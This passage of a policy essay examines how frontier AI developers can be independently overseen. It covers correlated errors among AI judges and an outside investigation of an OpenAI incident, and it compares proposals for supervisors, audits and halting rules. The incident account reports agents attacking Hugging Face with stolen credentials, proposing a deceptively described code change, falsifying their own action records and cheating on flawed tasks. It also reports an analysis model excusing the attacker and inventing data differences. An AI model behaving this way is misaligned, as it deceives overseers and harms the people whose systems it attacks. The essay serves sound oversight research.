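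A company can also suppress a failure by blocking the report instead of changing it to a pass. A system with a published pass then still has only a 5.3% chance of being unsafe. If the company blocks half of the failing reports, two-thirds of the systems with a blocked report are unsafe, but readers who don't know that a review took place can't tell these systems from ones that nobody has examined.

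### Two judges with the same blind spot

A developer can reply that it doesn't rely on a single check. In its November post, OpenAI describes several layers of protection, designed so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. A second layer adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as the first.

Suppose two judges each miss a share m of the failures they look at. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a given failure with probability m × m. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss it with probability m, and the second judge is useless. A correlation r measures where they fall between these extremes, from 0 to 1:

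P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two judges each miss 20% of failures, both miss 4% when the correlation between their misses (r) is 0, 12% when it is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second judge misses 60% of the failures that the first one misses.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how much different models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. The paper also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

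Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

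Models used as judges may also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it preferred that text to text written by people or other models.

These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and mostly asked them to give short answers or grade short texts. Judging whether an agent has done something dangerous over several million words is a different task, so the 60% is not a suitable value for r in the formula. But the finding about capability suggests that the problem won't go away as models improve.

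When a company uses one of its models to judge the others, the judge has probably learned from much of the same data, by similar methods. It is therefore likely to share blind spots with any other judge the company has built, which raises r, the correlation between their misses. If it also tends to accept the reasoning of similar models, it will miss a larger share of failures by itself, which raises m. Two judges that each miss 30% of failures, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5%. One unbiased judge that misses 20% would do almost as well.

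Buying a judge from a rival company should help, though probably less than one might expect. A company could also measure the problem by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many each judge misses and how many they all miss. People would have to plant or at least check these failures, because an AI that invents test cases may leave out failures it can't recognise.

### Six days at OpenAI

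After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders examine its agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their working conditions in enough detail to show how each limit hindered their work.

OpenAI originally planned for two days. The three arrived on the evening of 29 July and started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. They asked for more and received about 200, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which came late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

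OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 August. This time they took a random sample of messages, tried to trace them to the agents that had written them, and found that most of the attack was missing from their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the investigators understood. They could then trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

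The new data changed the findings. During the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that misstated an action or its result. The cases they found were small, easily spotted experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out cleverer ones. If OpenAI had stopped at two days, as planned, they would have relied on the records without knowing that some had been falsified. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, which made the incident look worse.

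The assessors never got direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. They also couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. They used the models to read OpenAI's own records, so METR gained little financially, but they could not have done the work without this access. OpenAI also set the limit on how fast they could read, and at their request raised it tenfold between the first visit and the third.

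OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack, did most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. For one early chart, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two datasets. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

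GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent reporting this didn't make clear that the proposal was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first may have overstated its seriousness, since the other agents on the message board had approved of what the attacker did.

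This looks like the shared blind spot one would expect from the experiments on AI judges, and the second opinion seems to have made the error worse. It is only one anecdote, though, and another company's model might have made the same excuses. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying to them, but they doubt they would have detected it. They also believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. But they had only six days for over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had no real alternative to using the model.

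OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. It had, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. This was useful to know, but the agreement ruled out asking how the behaviour had arisen in training, so readers can't compare the test's contribution with that of OpenAI's training methods.

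Several other subjects were also out of scope, including:

- whether the agents had attacked anyone else for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face
- the message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would

The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and said to each other during one week in July. It is weaker evidence of their motives, because that part relied most on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of their reasoning. It is no evidence of whether OpenAI's next training run would be safe, which is what a safety case has to establish.

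Even so, outsiders with six days and a borrowed model added a great deal. The first public account described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. Perez notes that the reports OpenAI and the investigators published on 26 August instead described hundreds of agents acting together. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, which would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

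On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has to an airline. That is a fair standard for OpenAI, but its failure to meet it doesn't justify dismissing the findings. Most of what the commenter objected to is known only because the investigators disclosed it.

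### What a report should disclose

Readers can't remove a company's influence from an assessment, but they can allow for it if the assessor describes it. One way METR does this is by labeling each entry in the list of model evaluations on its website, as shown in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 is marked "Partnership", and an evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen is marked "No company involvement". The labels are quick to read, but "Partnership" can cover very different terms, since a partner may be able to veto a report, redact it, or only comment on a draft.

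METR also opens some reports with a one-sentence statement about redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. The Hugging Face report opens with a similar statement about OpenAI. Readers have to trust these statements, but making a false one would be a serious risk for METR, which depends on its reputation, particularly when the company's employees know what was removed.

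OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, down from over a hundred in the private version. The investigators also say they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few assessors would admit to such a worry, and it is a reason to scrutinize the report's tone more than its facts.

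Reports should state how many reviews the company commissioned or allowed, including those it never published, because readers can learn from a company's silence about a review only if they know the review took place. A public register that lists each review when it starts would be enough. Assessors should also say who set the pass mark and when. If the assessed company set it after the results came in, passing is weak evidence of safety, even if the pass mark is sensible.

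If AI models did part of the analysis, the report should name them, their maker and any safeguards that were switched off, and give the share of planted failures they missed. Wijk and colleagues did most of this. They named GPT-5.6 Sol and said OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity filters for them because the filters had interfered with reading about an attack. They had no time to measure its error rate properly, and said there were probably mistakes they hadn't caught.

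In its two reports on OpenAI, Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't answer, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Such a list would be most useful if it separated questions that nobody yet knows how to answer from those that the company didn't let the assessor ask. Readers can attribute the first kind to the state of the science, but the second kind should make them wonder what the assessor would have found.

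A company that publishes its own safety case could also disclose how it reached its ruling. OpenAI's guidelines provide for staff to record dissents before a run goes ahead. If OpenAI published the number of dissents and whether its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the case, readers would at least know whether anyone had argued against passing it. A company might worry that publishing dissents would discourage staff from writing them, but even a count without names or technical details would be better than nothing.

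## How can the powers be separated, and what does separation cost?

Disclosing a developer's influence over an assessment helps readers account for it but does not remove it. Five proposals would reduce that influence. They differ on who should hold the five powers, especially the power to halt a model when its developer wants to continue.

### A supervisor inside the laboratory

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning embedded evaluators into supervisors. Each frontier laboratory would host a team with an employee's access and the power to stop any action on a published list: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The person holding this power wouldn't report to the chief executive, and the laboratory couldn't dismiss them. The laboratories would pay into a common fund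 run by an independent body, so that none paid its own supervisor directly.

Most concerns would go to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit on each step, and would never lead to a stop. In an emergency the supervisor could stop an action at once, but only briefly, and only the independent body could extend the stop. The laboratory would have a fast right of appeal. If anybody overrode the supervisor, the public would learn who did it and why. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, so others could review them.

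The proposal needs an independent body with more power than the paper's own outline of such a body provides. The body would run the fund, define what counts as a completed safety review, hear escalated concerns and decide whether a stop continues. But in the outline, five to seven members would read companies' written answers about who controls what and publish a judgment on whether the answers are adequate. They wouldn't inspect models and couldn't stop anything. Such a body could tell the public that a laboratory had ignored its supervisor, but it couldn't decide at short notice whether a training run should stay off. Somebody would have to found a second body or give the first one engineers and far more authority.

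### A state supervisor

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes giving the job to public servants. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The supervisors would receive regular reports on safety measures and test results. They could also request more information, interview employees at any level and sit in on company meetings, so they would learn about models used only internally. At first they might do little more than spread good practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

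Wills argues that this suits a field in which many of the worst dangers are still speculative. A legislature that writes detailed rules now will probably get them wrong, whereas a supervisor can watch, learn and hold back until there is evidence of a problem. The drawback is that one agency would formally hold all the powers, as with the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It would gather the evidence, rule on it, order the halt and presumably decide when the halt ends. Wills accepts that such wide discretion conflicts somewhat with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. He proposes careful design and good hiring as safeguards. After the Fable order, a developer might reasonably want a stronger safeguard, such as a tribunal outside the agency that rules on contested halts.

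### Private regulators with a public licence

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposed that the government decide what regulation must achieve and that private regulators, some of them nonprofits, work out how to achieve it. The government would license several regulators in each field, and they would compete to sell their services to the companies they regulate. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), stresses that each regulator must show that its methods meet the government's targets or lose its licence, so regulators don't compete on how well they serve the public.

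The idea is to draw private money and talent into a job that governments struggle to staff. The danger is that companies choose their own regulator, as Countrywide did. *Both eyes open* (2023) used a game-theory model to study what rewards would keep private regulators alert. Paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can backfire, because companies learn how hard the regulators are looking and adjust. The paper favors rewarding regulators routinely and withholding the reward when the government finds they missed something they should have caught. That looks sensible, but the government needs its own way to discover what they missed, like the repeat readings in Gujarat. The model also assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator.

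Existing schemes for independent verification are voluntary. In the one promoted by Fathom (2026), a state sets safety goals and authorises independent verifiers. Companies that pass get a seal of approval, as well as evidence that can help them if they are sued. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's verifier and auditor bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. Neither requires any company to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

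In November Newsom published recommendations for a stricter version. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of his expert advisers, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). She has separately proposed requiring companies to use licensed private regulators. The state would write the baseline standards. Licensed verifiers would turn them into tests, keep assessing the models and send their unredacted findings to the state's regulators. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials might also assign the verifiers to companies. It quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told state senators that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

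The halting power would stay with the state. Officials could order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate. The court appeal and the rule for ending an order both improve on the federal Kill Switch bill. But unless the law names somebody else, the officials who ordered the halt would also decide when the danger had passed.

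None of this is law yet. In *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Saxena reported on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted a bill and that Newsom wanted legislators to pass it before he leaves office.

### Audits with a stated level of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the halting power where it is and using audits to improve the evidence. Its lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Auditors would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and what it does with unreleased models.

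Every audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more private information and relies less on the company's own statements. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything that mattered. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4. The labels would at least stop a company from presenting a quick look at one model as a full inspection. Audit findings would also lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer held, which could happen within days.

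The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" similar to the board that Congress created after Enron. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and the proposal would give these organizations a larger role.

A developer that failed an audit could carry on, though it might lose insurance or government contracts, and its board would receive the full report. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Graded audits are therefore most useful as evidence for somebody who can order a halt.

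### More than one off switch

Perez starts from the six sites where someone can halt an agent. Each party that controls a site would have to keep the ability to stop its part. Before deployment, everyone needed to carry out a halt would agree to a common plan. In an emergency, the agency overseeing the system could order cloud companies, firms that host models, and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a particular activity.

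The agency would have to give reasons and avoid disrupting other users as far as possible. Its order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that the halt was necessary. The agency would also specify in the order the conditions for resuming the activity and who may certify that they have been met. Affected parties would get a prompt review. Of the five designs, this one has the most complete restart rule.

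The main difficulty in separating the powers is coordination. Even a single authority would need a reliable way to reach every site, a sequence for shutting them down, and confirmation that each halt had taken effect. Splitting the authority among several agencies would make all of this harder. Voluntary cooperation also has limits. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, but one participant recalled that nobody could be forced to do anything "because they'd quit". Giving more people the power to stop a system also gives an impostor more people to imitate, so a stop command needs authentication that the system can't tamper with.

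Perez would also limit what an agent can do irreversibly before anyone stops it. The law could require a delay for certain actions, during which a payment wouldn't settle and a deleted file could be recovered. This measure would have helped the bookkeeping firm's customer more than any other in the five designs, because her tax records would still exist.

| Design | Sets the standard | Evaluates | Adjudicates | Halts | Allows a restart |
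|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in each laboratory (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | A contract with a published list of stops; an independent body defines a completed review | The resident supervisor | The supervisor first, then the independent body | The supervisor, briefly; the independent body can extend | The halt lapses unless the independent body extends it |
| State supervisor (Wills) | The legislature sets the scope; the agency fills in the rest | The agency, using company reports and its own inquiries | The agency | The agency | No separate rule |
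| Licensed private regulators (regulatory markets) | Government sets outcomes; private regulators set technical requirements | Private regulators | Private regulators, subject to government checks | State officials, in California's version | State officials lift the order when the danger passes; a court can suspend it sooner |
| Graded audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Company policies, the law and industry practice | Accredited auditors | Auditors rule on claims; the company rules on release | The company | The company |
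| Several stopping points (Perez) | The legislature | Regulators, with evidence from developers, deployers and outside evaluators | The overseeing agency, with prompt review | Whoever controls each site, on the agency's order | Whoever the order names, on conditions it states |

### Any one, or all three?

When several parties share the power to halt, somebody must decide how many of them must agree to a halt. Suppose a laboratory's head of safety, its resident supervisor and a state agency each judge the same system. Each would halt a safe system 5% of the time and fail to halt a dangerous one 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

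If any one of them may halt the system, a safe system keeps running only when all three judge it correctly, and a dangerous one keeps running only when all three miss it:

P(wrongful halt) = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

P(missed halt) = 0.3³ = 2.7%

If all three must agree, the figures reverse:

P(wrongful halt) = 0.05³ = 0.0125%

P(missed halt) = 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

Requiring all three supervisors to agree on a halt reduces wrongful halts to one in 8,000, but it means they miss about two dangerous systems in three. A company could therefore look better supervised but become harder to stop by adding supervisors and requiring them all to agree. Requiring only two of the three to agree gives a wrongful halt rate of 0.7% and a miss rate of 21.6%.

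The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose, as before, that a dangerous system does $10 billion of harm and a halt costs $100 million, and that one system in a thousand is dangerous. Leaving aside the cost of justified halts, a rule's average loss per system is:

0.001 × P(missed halt) × $10 billion + 0.999 × P(wrongful halt) × $100 million

A two-stage rule would let any one of the three holders halt the system for three days, at a cost of $10 million. Two of the three would then have to agree to extend the halt. Suppose that three days of investigation cut each holder's error rate to 2% on safe systems and 10% on dangerous ones. A majority would then wrongly extend 0.12% of the halts on safe systems and wrongly end 2.8% of those on dangerous ones. Since no holder halts 2.7% of dangerous systems at the first stage, the two-stage rule would miss 5.4% of dangerous systems in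 total.

| Rule | Wrongful halts | Missed halts | Average loss per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 5% | 30% | $8.0 million |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 2.7% | $14.5 million |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 21.6% | $2.9 million |
| All three | 0.0125% | 65.7% | $6.6 million |
| Any one for three days, then two of three | 14.3% for three days; 0.02% for longer | 5.4% | $2.0 million |

These figures are invented, but the reasoning behind the last row applies generally. A false alarm costs little when the halt is short, so one person can safely be allowed to order a short halt. A long halt is expensive and should require more people and better evidence. If one system in a hundred were dangerous, the two-stage rule would do even better, with an average loss of $6.9 million compared with $22.3 million for the two-of-three rule.

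The argument works only if the holders use the three days to learn something and the danger is close. A second vote on the same evidence would release many of the dangerous systems that the first vote had caught. If the danger is more than three days away, the holders can investigate while the system keeps running, which is less disruptive than halting it. That is a good reason for Perez and the Californian advisers to reserve emergency orders for imminent harm.

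All these calculations are less reliable if the holders share blind spots. If the three holders always made the same mistakes, every single-stage rule would give the same result as one holder alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a Talmudic rule that freed the accused if every judge voted guilty, on the view that if none of the judges found anything in his favour, they had stopped looking. Three supervisors who always agree should raise a similar concern.

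### When the emergency period ends

Somebody must also decide what happens if the holders can't agree when a temporary halt runs out. Rosenbacke et al. and Perez would let the halt lapse, so whoever wants to keep the system off would have to win agreement. Perez also discusses research on processors that run only while somebody keeps renewing their authorisation. With such processors, a deadlock would leave the system off.

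The better default depends on who would be harmed by waiting. If the halt concerns a training run or an unreleased model, waiting mostly harms the developer, and it seems reasonable to keep the system off until two of the three holders are satisfied. If hospitals already use the model, a deadlock that keeps it off could hurt patients, so the halt should lapse or narrow to the dangerous use. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service during an interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. Halting would then do less harm, and a regulator would have less reason to hesitate.

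A three-day temporary halt needs two further rules. Whoever called the halt shouldn't be able to call another on the same evidence when it expires, or one person could keep a system off indefinitely. The developer also shouldn't be able to restart the system alone during the three days, or the halt would bind the developer only as long as the developer agreed to it.

### What separation costs

Every additional body takes time. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, points out that AI systems are already evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. To measure the gap, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. The supervisor would do the timing, and the independent body would define in advance what counted as a completed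 review. The laboratory would also commit in advance to what must be finished before it takes the next big step. Both numbers are easy to manipulate, and a quick review may be better than a slow one. But they would show whether a company was starting new models while serious questions about the last one remained unanswered, which is when the supervisor is supposed to cause delay.

Sharing information with more people creates more chances for it to leak. Wills concedes that a supervisor holding secrets from several developers would be an attractive target for hackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms that test their defences. These precautions reduce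 the risk but don't remove it, and a stolen frontier model could do more damage than a stolen set of accounts. It makes sense to give the holder of each power only the access that power requires. An evaluator may need to examine the model's inner workings, while a judge reviewing a halt usually needs only the evidence for that halt.

Distinguishing evaluation from adjudication also helps with the shortage of experts. If five bodies each needed a full team of AI researchers, separation would fail for lack of staff. Evaluators would need most of those researchers, but people from other fields could do much of the adjudicating with technical advice, as judges do in patent cases. Brundage and colleagues would let small auditing organisations form consortia to cover each other's gaps. Governments rarely match the industry's salaries, but Wills argues that they can offer the authority to make decisions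 that matter. That may attract some people from organisations whose only power is to publish.

Having three supervisors can also lead each to do less because the other two are watching. In the arithmetic above, this would raise each supervisor's 30% rate of missed halts. If any one of the three can halt a system, each could miss up to two-thirds of the dangerous systems before the group did worse than a single supervisor who misses 30%. If all three must agree, any drop in effort immediately leads to more missed halts. Naming a person responsible for each important decision should help, but Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that too much personal exposure is also harmful because people then choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Reviewers should therefore judge how a person made a decision, not how it turned out.

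Supervision has fixed costs, which weigh more on a small developer than on Anthropic or OpenAI. The Center for Democracy & Technology has warned that rules for frontier AI could become "regulatory moats" that protect large companies from competition, according to Broadband Breakfast. Wills would supervise only developers of the most capable systems, which would exempt most small firms. A levy can also rise with a company's spending. Koivula and Tlaie suggested a levy of 0.05% of capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. A start-up with $20 million of such spending would owe $10,000. The larger burden would be staff time spent answering questions, and a shared supervisory service could take on only part of that.

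A developer might respond to a strict supervisor by moving abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a laboratory facing a halt to years of work could leave the contract, restructure, or move the work to a country where the contract doesn't apply. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. Governments also have some leverage, because large data centres are hard to move and developers want to sell in rich markets. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026). If those countries passed similar laws based on the statement, developers would have fewer places to go. Signing a statement is easy, though, and a single large country that welcomed unsupervised laboratories could undo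 much of the effect.

Competitors who refuse to join pose a related problem, because a laboratory that accepts stops while its rivals don't may only fall behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule borrowed from treaties, under which the stops take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. This protects the first to sign, but it also lets every laboratory support the scheme in public while waiting for others to sign. The rule does nothing about developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone can then run the model and there is no single company in which to place a supervisor. A law can bind companies that won't volunteer, so it handles refusals to join much better than a contract does. The contract's main advantage is that laboratories could start sooner and learn which rules work.

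Finally, the new body may end up serving the companies. A laboratory could agree to grounds for a halt so narrow that no real event would meet them. The laboratory's supervisors may face the same temptations as resident bank examiners. *Both eyes open* raises the possibility that AI companies will buy the start-ups set up to regulate them. Most of the designs include defences such as pay that the company doesn't control, waiting periods between jobs, and open records of what a supervisor asked for and didn't get. Koivula and Tlaie add rotating the assessors and a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. These measures work better against bribery and fear than against friendship or shared assumptions, for which the most promising remedy is to have someone with a different background review the supervisor's work.

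### Who supervises the supervisor?

That reviewer could also be lazy, mistaken or captured, and so could whoever reviewed the reviewer. One response is to add more layers of review. Brundage and colleagues, for example, put an auditor of auditors above the auditors and a government above that.

The chain doesn't have to be endless to be useful. Suppose ten audits in a hundred are bad and each further layer of checking finds 80% of the remaining ones. The first extra layer finds eight, the second finds 1.6 and the third about 0.3. If each layer costs roughly the same, the third probably isn't worth paying for. A more serious weakness is that whoever controls the last link controls everything below it, and nobody is in a position to object. For example, a president who can dismiss the head of the body that audits the auditors has some control over every audit.

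The alternative is to put no single body above all the others. A fund pays the evaluators but doesn't choose them. The evaluators send their findings to an agency and may publish them if the agency ignores them. The agency can order a halt but must defend it before a court, which can lift the halt but can't order one. Each body has some means of exposing or correcting another, as Madison wanted for the branches of government.

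Mutual checks can also prevent action. If every body must consent to stopping a system, the rule is unanimity, which misses most of the dangerous systems. The bodies should therefore mostly check each other's general conduct and review emergency halts afterward, when there is time to argue. Mutual checks also work poorly if the same few dozen people move between all the bodies and share a view of what is dangerous.

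Publishing a judgment helps even when nobody can enforce it. In Sweden, a council of senior judges called Lagrådet publishes an opinion on whether a proposed law is legally sound before parliament votes. It can't block the law, but a government that goes ahead despite its objections must do so openly. An AI supervisor couldn't publish everything, because a report on a weak safeguard may help an attacker. But it could nearly always publish that it had made a decision, who made it, and when the reasons will become public.

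Fixed terms protect supervisors from whoever appointed them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three-year terms for the members of their independent body, with removal only by a majority of the other members. They would also limit any one contributor to 20% of the body's funding. A clique of members could still protect each other, but only until their terms ran out. The outline leaves open who would appoint the members, which may matter more than any rule about removing them.

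Courts are the most independent of these checks, but they mostly catch wrongful halts, because a developer that loses money from one has a strong reason to sue. When a supervisor fails to halt a dangerous system, the people at risk may not know there was a decision to challenge. A supervisor that is sued only when it halts systems will learn to halt fewer of them, including dangerous ones.

Perez's proposals for the EU would help to correct this. If a deployer presented credible evidence that a system should stop, the authority would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. A hospital, for example, could insist on a ruling about the software it uses. Outside evaluators could contest the authority's findings and would be entitled to an answer. Under the AI Act, a patient can already complain to the authority, but the authority need only take the complaint into account.
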